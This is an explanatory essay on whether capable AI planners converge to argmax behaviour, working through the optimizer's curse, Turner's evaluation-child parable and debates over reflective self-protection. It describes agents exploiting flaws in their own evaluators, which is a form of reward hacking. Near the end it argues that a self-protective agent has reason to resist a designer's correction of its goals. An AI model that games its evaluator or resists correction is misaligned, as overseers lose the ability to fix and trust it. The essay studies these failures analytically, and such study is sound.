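# Do capable agents converge to argmax behaviour despite reflective self-protection?

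## Planning by argmax and why it is said to defeat itself

An agent that plans has to come up with possible courses of action and then judge them. The simplest way to do both is to score every available course of action and carry out the one that scores highest. Mathematicians call picking the highest-scoring option argmax, short for "the argument of the maximum". Decision analysts recommend roughly this procedure to their clients, and theorists have built idealised agents around it. One is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every sequence of actions it could take.

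In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that planning by argmax defeats itself, because an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest score will tend to find plans that exploit errors in its own scoring. Turner also argued that a capable agent able to reason about its own thinking would foresee this problem and avoid it. The dispute is over whether capable agents would do so or would end up behaving like argmax planners anyway.

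If capable agents converge on argmax, a flaw in how an agent judges plans will eventually determine what it does, so a safe agent needs judgement with no exploitable flaws. Turner doubts that anyone will achieve this. Otherwise, fallible judgement may be good enough, as it usually is for people.

### A machine for making diamonds

Turner's running example is an AI whose designers want it to make an enormous number of diamonds. One part of the AI proposes plans. Another part, the evaluator (Turner calls it the "grader"), scores each plan, for example by predicting how many diamonds it would yield. A plan is a sequence of actions the agent could take, which can include deciding what to think about next.

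The evaluator can be a mathematical function inside the agent, rather than a person or device that the agent could bribe or break into. This function takes a plan and the agent's beliefs and returns an expected number of diamonds. Turner's argument concerns plans that make the function return the wrong number, so it does not depend on the agent being able to tamper with anything.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If an agent can do one of two things at each step, it has two plans of one step, four of two steps and eight of three. At twenty steps it has 1,048,576, and at forty about 1.1 trillion. In general, b possible actions per step and T steps give b^T plans, so doubling the planning horizon squares the number. An agent that has many possible actions and plans years ahead has more plans than anyone could list. Most of them are useless sequences of movements,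 but argmax covers them all, including the other plans that Turner worries about.

Turner thinks the possible plans also include adversarial inputs, which score far above their real worth because they exploit a flaw in the evaluator. He gives examples for three evaluators, each of which might look sensible at first. The first is a group of cognitively enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce and then write down a number. Human minds are not secure against every possible input, so some plan would impair all of these people, end their deliberation early and make them write down a huge number.

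The agent could instead score plans without humans, using a model that predicts the world a century ahead and a formula that counts diamond crystals in the prediction. The winning plan may then create many diamonds that exist only briefly on the day of the count, or it may simply be the plan the model is most wrong about. Alternatively, the agent could have something like a human concept of a diamond and score plans by how strongly the predicted future triggers that concept. The winning plan then fills the future with whatever triggers the concept most strongly, which probably isn't diamonds.

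Turner argues that the problem remains even if the evaluator gives a terrible score to anything suspicious, such as a diamond plan that starts with the agent programming a superintelligence. A list of bans is part of the evaluator, so it also has to be right about every plan. Choosing a simpler goal doesn't help either. He considers petting dogs, planting flowers and moving a single strawberry, and finds the same problem each time a powerful enough search runs over a large space of real-world plans. He takes this as a sign that the problem comes from the set-up and has little to do with the goal.

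Some also hope that judging plans is easier than inventing them, so that the evaluator can always stay ahead of the planner. Turner thinks this fails in the case that matters, where the planner has a good model of the evaluator and targets its weak points.

Argmax defeats itself in the sense that one part of the agent searches for the highest number, wherever it is, while another part has to resist what the search finds. An agent that wanted diamonds would be spending effort on both.

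Considering one more plan can't hurt as long as the agent can tell when that plan is worse than the others, because the agent then just doesn't carry it out. The natural thought that an extra plan can never hurt leaves out this condition.

### The optimizer's curse

Turner describes the problem as an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, which decision analysts already knew about. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and choosing the highest favours options whose value was overestimated.

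In their first example, three options each have a true value of exactly zero, and the estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Ben-Haim (2019), working through the paper in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows that this average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Since every option is worth zero, these figures are also the average disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate.

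The general proof is short. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the champion. Start from the amount by which the pick falls short of its estimate:

(pick's estimate − pick's true value) ≥ (pick's estimate − champion's true value) ≥ (champion's estimate − champion's true value)

The first step holds because the champion's true value is at least as high as the pick's, and the second because the pick's estimate is at least as high as the champion's. The last quantity averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the champion is determined by true value alone. So the pick's average disappointment is at least zero.

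Real plans differ in worth, so a better model lets the true values vary as well. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one). Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of two and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.414. The highest of three standard normal draws averages 0.846, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a survey of methods for computing such figures. The highest score among three plans therefore averages about 0.846 × 1.414 = 1.20.

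Each score is the sum of true value and error, which have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The plan that scored 1.20 is therefore worth about 0.60, and the other 0.60 is error.

Now let the agent compare a million plans, which takes only twenty two-way decisions. The highest of a million standard normal draws averages a little under 4.87, by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. Multiplying by 1.414 gives a top score of about 6.88, half of which is again real. The same arithmetic fills in the steps between:

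| Plans compared | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The disappointment column grows all the way down, which is the optimizer's curse, but so does the column before it, which shows what the chosen plan is worth. An agent that compares a million plans ends up with one worth 3.44, while an agent that compares three gets 0.60, so it would be foolish to stop at three just to reduce disappointment. The curse alone doesn't make search harmful, because the winning plan can be much worse than it looks and still be better than every alternative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, also concedes this in *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay otherwise about the dangers of strong optimisation.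 He notes that when score and worth are jointly normal and positively correlated, taking the top score is still the best strategy available.

The exponential growth in the number of plans with the horizon does not change this by itself. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln n), which for b^T plans is √(2T ln b). The top score, and with it the disappointment, therefore grows only about as fast as the square root of the horizon. Planning four times as far ahead roughly doubles both.

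Two other things soften the curse. One is a real gap between the options. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, with the same random errors as before, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 and the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73%. If the values are −3, 0 and 3, the disappointment is 0.07 and the chance of a correct choice 98%. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected a simulation error that had made the curse look milder in their original paper.)

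The other is shared error. An evaluator that overrates every plan by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Plans that begin with the same steps, or depend on the same prediction about the world, will share some of their errors. The table treats the errors of its million plans as independent, so it slightly overstates the problem.

Wider search can do damage when it adds options whose values the agent estimates much less accurately. Yudkowsky imagines ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates are off by about $100. On average, the highest estimate will be about $12 among the good five and about $96 among the bad five. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore usually pick a bad one and lose $20, when it would have gained $10 by considering only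 the good five.

The distribution of the errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normally distributed errors, the link between score and real worth among the top scorers weakens only extremely slowly, whereas rare but very large errors can make further selection harmful. Turner's adversarial inputs are errors of the second kind, since a plan that gets the evaluator to return an astronomical number is nothing like a draw from a normal distribution. The textbook form of the curse isn't enough for his case against argmax, which needs such plans to exist and the search to reach them.

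The search can run into the evaluator's errors without going through the plans one at a time. Yudkowsky points out that a method which starts from one plan and keeps making small changes that raise the score is still selecting from a huge space, and will still move towards the evaluator's errors wherever they raise the score.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which is to treat the scores as the noisy measurements they are. Before looking at any scores, the agent writes down a prior: how good it expects options of this kind to be, and how much they vary. It also writes down how large it thinks its scoring errors are. Then it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to combine each score with the prior, and it ranks options by the result. In practice this shrinks high scores back towards what the agent expected in the first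 place. For normal distributions the corrected estimate is

prior mean + [variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)] × (score − prior mean)

In the million-plan example both variances are one and the prior mean is zero, so the agent halves every score. The winning plan's score falls from 6.88 to 3.44, which is what the plan is worth on average, so the expected disappointment is zero.

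The agent still picks the same plan, though, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged. Here the remedy changes only the agent's expectations, which helps it plan a budget but doesn't help if it has picked a bad plan.

It changes the choice only when the agent trusts some scores more than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. One box has a label of 50, which is exact. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but the chooser sees only their labels, which could be off by as much as 20 either way: 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A naive chooser takes the box marked 60. The highest of nine unreliable labels is probably too high, though, and a chooser who allows for this takes the box marked 50.

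How well the same correction works depends on the accuracy of the prior and the error estimates. In Yudkowsky's example, it would prevent the loss if the agent knew that its estimates of the bad five were off by $100, but not if the agent believed they were off by $2, like its other estimates.

If the agent in the table's example takes the standard deviation of its errors to be 0.5 when it is really 1, it will keep 80% of each score instead of half. With three plans to choose from, it then expects 0.96 and gets 0.60, a shortfall of 0.36. If it searches a million plans, it expects 5.50 and gets 3.44, so the shortfall is more than five times as large just because the search was wider. Yudkowsky concludes that a search over a very wide space will tend to land on any large flaws in the prior or in the error estimates. He allows that an agent can reason safely about a large space if it has a good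 prior and knows the size of its errors, if its estimates are very precise, if most of the error is common to all the options, or if the best options are ahead by more than the uncertainty. These conditions are hard to meet for an agent that plans over the whole real world.

Ben-Haim asks where one would get the probability distributions that the remedy requires. He prefers to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that would still reach it under the largest errors, which replaces maximising value with maximising robustness. Statisticians who run many online experiments face the same problem. They use one set of experiments both to pick the winning change and to measure its effect, so the estimate comes out too high. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a Bayesian correction with separate shrinkage for each experiment, partly to make the answer depend less on the choice of prior.

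Opinion among alignment theorists has moved in the same direction. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, once claimed that Bayesian updating solves the simplest kind of selection error, where a score is the true value plus noise. Demski (2019) retracted that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, writing that updating doesn't fully solve even this kind.

Turner accepts that no agent can avoid the optimizer's curse in every case, but he disputes how bad it has to be. Someone who compares three research projects for next month, and happens to be grumpy while thinking about the second, may well pass over the best one. This is an example of the curse, but the harm is minor. The curse is most severe when an agent considers every possible plan or actively tries to get a high score.

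### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner explains the second of these with a parable. A mother wants her son, who has been messing about at school, to take his education seriously, and she can choose what he will care about. In one version he is "evaluation-child", who cares extremely strongly about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the other he is "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

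At first there is nothing to tell them apart. Both boys settle down, and the mother relaxes.

Evaluation-child makes his choices by consulting a mental model of his mother. The model rates each plan for hard work and good behaviour, and he carries out the plan with the highest rating. As he gets cleverer, he notices that the ratings also depend on other things. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve being near the teacher get slightly higher ratings than they should. He starts working a little less so that he can spend more time near the gym teacher.

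Later, when he is far cleverer than any human, he examines how the model computes its ratings and finds that it returns ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine, if he makes a peculiar sequence of scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head to an exact angle. Since he has only ever wanted a high rating, he does that instead of his schoolwork.

Value-child grows just as clever. When he foresees that a plan involves slacking off, he drops it because he doesn't want to slack off. He could presumably discover the blackboard trick too, but he has no reason to look for it and no use for it if he finds it.

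Turner calls agents like evaluation-child grader-optimizers. The term caused some confusion, because almost any agent that plans has a part that rates plans, so he clarified it in December 2022. A grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only goal is to make its evaluator's output high. An agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimizer, as someone does when he thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun.

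By this definition, the man with the brother performs an argmax, because he picks the highest-rated of five plans, but he is not a grader-optimizer. Argmax is a way of choosing from a set, which can be small, whereas grader-optimization concerns what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner objects both to grader-optimization and to argmax over the whole space of plans because each exposes the evaluator to the inputs most likely to make it fail.

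The parable assumes part of its conclusion. It stipulates that Value-child has exactly the values his mother hoped for, but instilling those values is a hard problem of its own. (Turner agrees that a superintelligent agent with the wrong values would be a disaster.) Value-child also has to judge whether a given plan amounts to working hard, and the story gives no reason to think his judgement is sounder than his mother's. If someone handed him a plan that only looked like hard work, he might accept it.

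The parable does show that the two children have different motives. Evaluation-child is looking for flaws in the evaluator, but value-child loses if he acts on a flaw in his own judgement, because he ends up not having worked hard. So value-child has a reason to avoid plans that would fool him. Whether he can avoid them is a separate question, which becomes more pressing as he considers more plans.

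### Two ways back to argmax

Turner answers that a reflective agent, one that can predict where its own thinking will lead, will avoid the kinds of search likely to fool it. The case against this view has two parts.

The convergence claim is that coherence (having preferences consistent enough to avoid sure losses), self-modification and competition all push capable agents back towards maximising. On this view, an agent that doesn't pursue the highest score will have inconsistent preferences, replace itself with a maximiser, or lose to a maximising rival.

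According to the meta-level claim, choosing what to think about is itself maximisation, one level up from choosing among plans. If an agent settles on a way of thinking because it looks best to the agent, the original problem returns, since a bad way of thinking can fool the agent just as a bad plan can.

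## How a reflective agent might protect its own judgement

Turner's reflective agent keeps its flawed evaluator and avoids the plans that would make the evaluator fail. It can do this because it decides what to think about.

### From wanting diamonds to choosing thoughts

The argument rests on shard theory, an account of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. In shard theory, a value is anything inside an agent that pushes its decisions in a particular direction in particular situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small learned rules about it. One might make getting candy a goal whenever he is hungry and some is within reach, and another might make his mouth water when he hears the word. If he lost the second rule, he would still like candy. Turner concludes that values can guide decisions even when they are rough and incomplete. He also thinks that a person's head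 probably contains nothing that returns a reliable candy score for every conceivable future, so there is nothing to run argmax on.

The argument's first premise is that thoughts about future thinking are decisions. A writer who wonders whether to spend another five minutes on a paragraph is choosing between more thinking and some other action. Turner supposes that an agent makes such choices with the same model it uses to predict the rest of the world. The writer would use that model to predict what will happen in their own mind, and from that whether five more minutes would improve the paragraph.

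An agent's values influence its decisions, including these. If the writer cares about the paragraph and about sleep, both will affect whether he carries on.

Turner then assumes the agent can predict that some lines of thought would fool it. His diamond-making agent could search through plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, some of which would trick it into believing that the simulation produces lots of diamonds. It could instead look for a better way to synthesise diamonds. It predicts that the first search would lead to few diamonds and the second to many, so it works on synthesis.

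An agent that wanted learning or candy instead of diamonds would also get less of it by fooling itself. Turner therefore predicts that reflective agents with very different values will all converge on avoiding adversarial inputs to those values.

He compares such an agent to a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself and isn't already in the house, he will stay away from it and try to change, because his values fail only there.

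Turner accepts that the agent will sometimes mispredict where a line of thought leads, but it isn't trying to make such mistakes.

### Two scores for one plan

Turner illustrates the mechanism with two made-up scores:

eval(evaluate the adversarial plan) = −1

eval(adversarial plan) = INT_MAX

INT_MAX is the programming name for the largest whole number an ordinary integer variable can hold. The two lines score different things, so they don't contradict each other. The first is the score for examining the plan in detail, and the second is the score the plan itself would get. The first score is low because the agent predicts that if it examined the plan, it would come to believe in it, carry it out and end up with few diamonds.

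Both numbers come from the same evaluator, which is right about the first and badly wrong about the second. The agent avoids the error because it scores the thinking first, decides against it, and never computes the second number. People do something similar when they turn down a free weekend that comes with a timeshare presentation. They suspect that they would sign, and until they hear the pitch, they can see that signing would be a mistake.

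Charles Foster, who gave Turner feedback on the argument, imagined interrupting an argmax planner mid-search and reading the trace, the list of nested function calls that a program prints when it stops unexpectedly. In this trace, the main program has called a deliberation function, which has listed every possible plan and called argmax. Argmax is applying the evaluator to each plan in turn, including adversarial ones.

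Foster pointed out that this agent asks what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it generated its plans by method Y. An agent that asked the second question would realize that listing every plan and picking the one with the highest score produces a plan that fools the evaluator, and it would stop using that method. Foster thought that future language models might realize this just from reading an article about the optimizer's curse. He left open what the agent should do instead.

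His version requires less of the agent than Turner's example does, because the agent can reject a whole way of searching on general grounds without having to recognise any particular plan as dangerous.

Vivek Hebbar, who also discussed the argument with Turner, described the same idea using two functions. One is an ideal utility function, which gives the true worth of every outcome. The other is the agent's evaluator, a rough attempt to approximate the ideal one. Suppose the agent uses its evaluator to score the plan "run argmax on my evaluator over many plans". The agent can take into account that the evaluator, because of how it works, must give very high scores to some plans that are worth very little, and that a wide search will find them. The argmax plan therefore gets a low score, and the agent doesn't carry it out. The same set-up explains why an agent would want to improve its evaluator.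 If it believes that a new one would be closer to the ideal, switching scores well on the old one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, found this tempting but didn't see how it could describe him, because he doesn't know what his ideal utility function is. Hebbar's example of one was, roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and reflected better. Dai said he had first read about that idea in a blog post, which left unclear what he had been approximating before then. Another commenter suggested a less demanding standard: a plan fools someone if it looks good in foresight and bad in hindsight, as when a friend talks him into trying a coffee that turns out to taste disgusting. Turner saw no need for an ideal function. In his view, the values that steer ordinary decisions also steer decisions about how to evaluate.

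But an agent can protect its judgement through reflection only if it has some standard besides its current score, so that it can regard its own evaluator as mistaken. If a high score is all it wants, the highest-scoring plan can't be a mistake. One of Turner's critics made this point about AIXI, which maximises a reward signal that comes from outside it and would not do better by its own standard if it stopped. A defender of Turner's position had claimed that any agent, on reflection, would discard grader-optimization as self-defeating, but he conceded that this went too far.

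### Turner's pseudocode

Turner sketched a program for an agent like value-child. It works like this:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing, predict its consequences and score them for diamonds.
2. Ask the agent's generative model, the part that comes up with ideas, for five modifications to the current plan.
3. For each one, predict where the modified plan would lead and score that.
4. If the score is higher than the current plan's, adopt the modified plan.
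5. Carry out the plan, which may itself consist of running a different kind of search. If that finishes the job, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The third step contains a slip. The program stores the modified plan as `newPlan`, but the next line predicts the consequences of `plan`, the old one, so the program compares the old plan's score with itself. If its predictions are repeatable, it never finds an improvement, so the agent rejects every modification and carries out its original plan of doing nothing. (If `modify` changes the old plan directly, the program does score the right plan, but rejected modifications stay in it.) Changing one word fixes this, and the slip doesn't affect Turner's argument.

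A larger gap is that the program doesn't spell out the reflective step. A comment above the faulty line reads "Reflectively predict consequences of this plan", but the line calls the same function that the program used to predict the consequences of doing nothing. The program never checks whether it is wise to score the five modifications before scoring them, and it never computes the −1 in Turner's pair of scores. If one of the five is an adversarial input, the corrected program gives it an enormous score and adopts it.

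Reflection could still happen at the fifth step, because a plan can be about what to think about. The program might consider "search for plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences", predict that this leads to few diamonds and reject it. That would protect the agent from choosing a bad search, but not from a bad idea among the five that the basic loop samples. Turner called the code preliminary and said he didn't yet have satisfying pseudocode for a reflective planner.

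### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was surprised by the program because he would have expected Turner to object to it. It looked to him like "a bog-standard consequentialist", an ordinary agent that chooses actions for their predicted results. The sampler proposes modifications, the loop keeps those that raise the evaluator's output, and Shah couldn't see any purpose for the sampler except raising that output. The program therefore seemed to be a grader-optimizer, which would mean that a grader-optimizer could plausibly work. If it wasn't one, Shah wanted to know what change would turn it into one.

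Turner first compared the program to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network in the direction that most reduces its error. This process doesn't reliably find the lowest error the network could reach. As evidence, he cited knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can bring the small network's error below what direct training achieves, which couldn't happen if direct training had found the minimum. By analogy, a loop that accepts small improvements differs from one that finds the highest possible score. Shah agreed that the two can differ but thought one was a decent first approximation of the other.

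Turner suggested that the program would become a grader-optimizer if the part that values diamonds were replaced with a part that values a high output from the diamond evaluator. Shah wrote out both versions. The first uses the agent's world model to predict how many diamonds a plan leads to, and the second uses it to predict what the diamond evaluator would return. Both choose plans by the output of a predictive model, so both need some way to detect plans that would trick that model. They also use the same planner, which searches equally hard in each. Shah concluded that the two could differ only in degree, in how well the evaluator detects tricks.

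Turner replied that the sampler would be different as well. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman rate plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning how to get what he cares about. An agent rewarded in training for high evaluator outputs would have learned tricks for producing them and would readily propose studying the evaluator's code, while an agent rewarded for making diamonds would propose things to do with diamonds. The second agent might come across a misleading plan by accident, but Turner would be surprised if it proposed an attack on its own evaluator.

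This is a good reply, but it attributes most of the protection to the sampler rather than to reflection. An agent with sensible habits of thought has some protection even if it never thinks about its own thinking. Shah answered that if the difference comes from training, Turner has to compare how training would go in each case, and he had compared only the finished agents. Training could also go wrong in subtler ways. Shah imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

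Turner said he was still "somewhat confused" about exactly where the line falls between grader-optimizers and other agents. He offered several definitions but thought none of them sufficient. According to one, a grader-optimizer plans around what the evaluator would output, while other agents just use the evaluator to rate plans higher or lower. At the end, Turner thought he and Shah at least agreed that his program wasn't a grader-optimizer, but Shah said he didn't have a clear enough concept of a grader-optimizer to agree.

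In a separate exchange with Dai, Turner gave a more practical test, which is to offer the agent the highest-scoring plan. A grader-optimizer wants that plan to carry it out. A reflective agent might be curious about the plan, but it wouldn't want to evaluate it and act on the result. Turner's corrected program fails this test because it would adopt the plan as soon as the sampler proposed it, and it would need the step that Turner left out in order to pass.

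Habits of thought can also stop fitting an agent's circumstances. One commenter imagined that value-child's school closes and he moves to a tropical island, where he studies online and his grandmother keeps baking him cakes. The habits that kept him working suited a classroom, so to get anything done in his first week he has to treat working hard as an explicit goal, look out for new distractions and plan around them. The commenter thought capable agents do this with all their values, working out what their habits are for and then pursuing that directly.

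If so, the child would have something to maximise, contrary to what Turner says about candy. But he could have an explicit goal and still refuse to consider some plans for reaching it. He would have the same reason as before to avoid plans that would fool him, but he would lose the help of habits that kept such plans from coming up.

### Seeing the danger in time

To avoid a dangerous thought, an agent has to judge it before thinking it through, so it has to rely on a summary. Some summaries reveal the danger, such as "plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences", but others don't. Evaluation-child's blackboard trick sounds pointless but harmless, and only its score suggests that anything is wrong.

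Foster's and Hebbar's versions partly avoid this problem, because the agent can give up a search method without examining any of the plans it would find. The agent can use such general reasoning to decide not to run argmax over everything, but not to work out which of the three plans it is considering is the bad one.

The agent also can't guard against a weakness it doesn't know about, however careful it is. The mother in Turner's parable doesn't realise that her crush on the gym teacher affects her ratings. If she were the agent trying to protect its own judgement, she would have no reason to be careful around plans that involve him.

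Dai said he knows adversarial inputs to his own judgement exist because he has done things he later regretted and has seen other people do obviously crazy things. His remedies include looking for patterns in people's mistakes, talking selectively to others and doing more philosophy. Learning from regret is a sensible way to find flaws, but it only works for mistakes the agent survives and later recognises.

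Turner replies that the agent isn't trying to find a hidden flaw, so it would have to stumble on one. That is true, but choosing by score favours overrated plans even when nobody is looking for them, as the optimizer's curse shows. How much this matters depends on how often such plans come up.

Dai thought dangerous thoughts come up fairly often. People are reflective and choose what to think about, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent harmful ideologies. Turner answered that in most of these cases somebody else is optimising the ideas to win over victims. Dai agreed that this happens and suggested Scientology as an example, but he thought many crazy religions and philosophies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner suspected that major religions have evolved to spread, without anyone having to design them to. But he did raise his estimate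 of how common dangerous thoughts are.

Dai added that an AI as capable as a whole human society might have to do as much searching as that society does, and that across a whole society, people often hit upon dangerous thoughts. The AI might also look for ideas that no human has had, which could be more dangerous.

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that a fraction p of the plans an agent considers are adversarial inputs that it fails to recognise, and that it considers n plans, each drawn independently. The chance that at least one of them is adversarial is

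1 − (1 − p)^n

One adversarial plan is enough to mislead the agent, because it outscores the others. Turner says that he usually considers at most three plans in a session. If one plan in a million is adversarial (an invented figure), the risk of considering at least one is 0.0003% with three plans, 0.1% with a thousand and 63% with a million. If reflection made such plans a hundred times rarer, the risk with a million plans would fall to about 1%, but it would still be 63% for an agent that considered a hundred million.

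Turner's argument holds only if self-protection improves at least as fast as search widens. This may happen, because a more capable agent should also have a better model of itself. Turner asked how large the risk was, but neither he nor Dai gave a value for p.

Dai also asked whether picking the best of the plans an agent hasn't ruled out is still argmax over a smaller set, and whether an agent that gives up argmax would lose to one that doesn't.

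### Fooled by whose standard?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, objected that the agent itself decides what counts as adversarial. Suppose a designer who wants diamonds builds an agent that also wants diamonds, but the agent's concept of a diamond differs from his. The agent may come up with something that the designer sees as exploiting a loophole. The agent would have no reason to avoid it, because it would see an excellent and original way to make diamonds. Byrnes thought the conflict between designer and evaluator was still present in Turner's picture, but "off-stage".

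(Byrnes also thought that Turner's real target was evaluators that are simple and never change. The two talked it over, and Turner put that disagreement down to unclear writing on his part. The point about who decides doesn't depend on it.)

The same issue came up in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, an online discussion of why safety measures must withstand attacks if nobody is attacking. One participant answered that the agent's own planner is the attacker, because it searches for whatever its evaluator scores highly. Another defended Turner's view. They argued about an agent whose learned idea of diamonds is generally correct but has gaps in edge cases, so it would count certain fakes ("Liemonds") as diamonds.

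Turner's defender asked why this agent would ever think about making Liemonds, since training had rewarded it for thinking about geology and processes that produce diamonds, and never for looking for loopholes in its idea of a diamond. The other participant replied that new kinds of fake may become possible once the agent leaves its training environment, and that making them would then be an obvious idea. He added that the fakes are adversarial inputs only from the trainers' point of view, and the agent would see nothing wrong with them. The defender still thought it was a mistake to assume that the agent will push towards the gaps in its evaluator when it could push in so many other directions.

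The defender has a point about motive, but an agent can run into borderline cases of its concept without looking for loopholes. In another discussion, one of Turner's critics imagined a diamond-making AI that finds a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. It runs fleets of factories, so even a saving of 0.001% is huge, and it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. An ordinary interest in efficiency has led it to the cases where its judgement is least reliable. The reply was that an agent that cares about diamonds would be careful here. It might look for savings that don't raise the question, or accept slightly lower purity only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold again.

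Two different failures are possible in these examples. In one, the agent fools itself into believing that cubic zirconia are diamonds and fills its vaults with them. It has fewer diamonds than it wanted and would regret the plan if it knew the facts. Reflective self-protection is supposed to prevent this failure.

If the agent knows exactly how impure its stones are and counts them as diamonds anyway, it hasn't made a mistake. Its designer is disappointed, but the agent has what it wanted and would do the same again. Reflection doesn't help the designer, because the agent correctly predicts that its plan will produce more of what it values.

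Turner argues that the second failure is not a case of the optimizer's curse. If a child likes mocha and his father likes latte, the child chooses mocha because he wants it, not because he is searching for drinks that he overrates by his father's standard. When an agent wants something very different from what people want, Turner attributes the harm to competition for resources rather than to errors in the agent's evaluator. He is right to set such cases aside when the question is whether a capable agent's own search will defeat its judgement.

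Good self-protection also makes an agent harder for its designer to correct. An agent that cares about its idea of a diamond has reason to keep that idea from changing, since a future version with a different idea would make things the current agent doesn't count as diamonds. If the idea is wrong, the agent has the same reason to resist a designer who tries to fix it.

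## What counts as argmax behaviour

Turner's answer to Dai was that he mainly objects to argmax over the whole space of plans. He also warned against calling reflective planning "restricted argmax", because the label hides how the agent actually thinks. Literally, Dai is right that picking the best of a few plans is still argmax. Whether that puts an agent in any danger is a separate matter. The claim that capable agents converge to argmax could mean any of the following:

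- The agent searches exhaustively. It scores every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score.
- Someone can describe the agent's behaviour as maximising something.
- The agent's choices maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values the possible outcomes.
- The agent's method of choosing puts strong selection pressure on a fixed evaluator. It often carries out plans that it would almost never have chosen if their scores had been ordinary.

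### Exhaustive search

No agent will score every plan in the real world, because there are too many. If converging to argmax meant searching exhaustively, the claim that capable agents do so would be false.

An agent can sometimes get the result of an exhaustive search without doing one. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each of forty steps, and a plan's score is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring steps. There are 10^40 plans, but the agent can find the best one by going through the steps in order and recording, for each action at each step, the best sequence that ends with it. That takes 39 × 100 = 3,900 small calculations.

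A commenter who disagreed with Turner's side used a design of this kind, called ThermodynamicBot. It favours possible futures according to their scores, and when its model of the world has a simple enough structure, it gets exactly the same answer as if it had scored them all. He added that the plans an agent skips to save time won't automatically be the adversarial ones. The scores of real plans rarely have such a simple structure, but he is right that limited computing power doesn't protect an agent by itself.

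### Describing behaviour as maximisation

Any behaviour maximises some score. For any rule that turns situations into actions, we can define a score that gives 1 to the action the rule produces and 0 to every other action, so that the rule always picks the highest-scoring action. In this sense, a stone maximises a score for lying still, and Turner's reflective agent maximises a score for acting as it does.

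So we learn nothing new from the fact that capable agents converge to behaviour that someone can describe this way. The description also implies no danger, because an adversarial input only works if the agent's choice depends on a score that differs from real worth. Here, someone made up the score afterwards to fit the choice.

A sensible thinker could be described as searching all plans through a filter that removes the bad ones, but Turner denies that people have such a filter in their heads. He predicts that an argmax over everything a person might value would return a useless plan, perhaps one that has the person twitching on the floor. People avoid such plans because they never think of them.

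### Expected utility

Expected utility is a stricter standard. The agent gives each outcome a fixed value, and the worth of a plan is

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

The values have to stay the same from one choice to the next, so an observer can't invent a new score for every action. The standard covers only which choices the agent makes, so an agent with excellent habits could meet it without comparing many plans.

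Falling for an adversarial input can be a failure to meet this standard. Suppose a simulated superintelligence tricks the diamond-making agent into adopting a plan. The plan has an enormous score, but given what the agent knew beforehand, it should have expected few diamonds. An agent that maximised expected diamonds would have rejected the plan.

The danger arises when a limited agent tries to maximise expected utility by estimating it for each plan and choosing the plan with the highest estimate. An argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility therefore counts against Turner's view only if it also shows that they will do so by searching hard for plans that score highest on flawed estimates.

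### Selection pressure

The danger lies in strong selection against a fixed evaluator that has large errors, whether or not the search is exhaustive.

One way to measure the pressure is to start with a base distribution p, where p(x) is the probability that the agent would have chosen plan x without looking at scores. If the agent actually chooses x with probability r(x), the ratio r(x)/p(x) is the factor by which the scores have changed the plan's probability. For a plan with a base probability of one in a million, a ratio of 3 isn't worrying, but a ratio of a million makes the plan certain.

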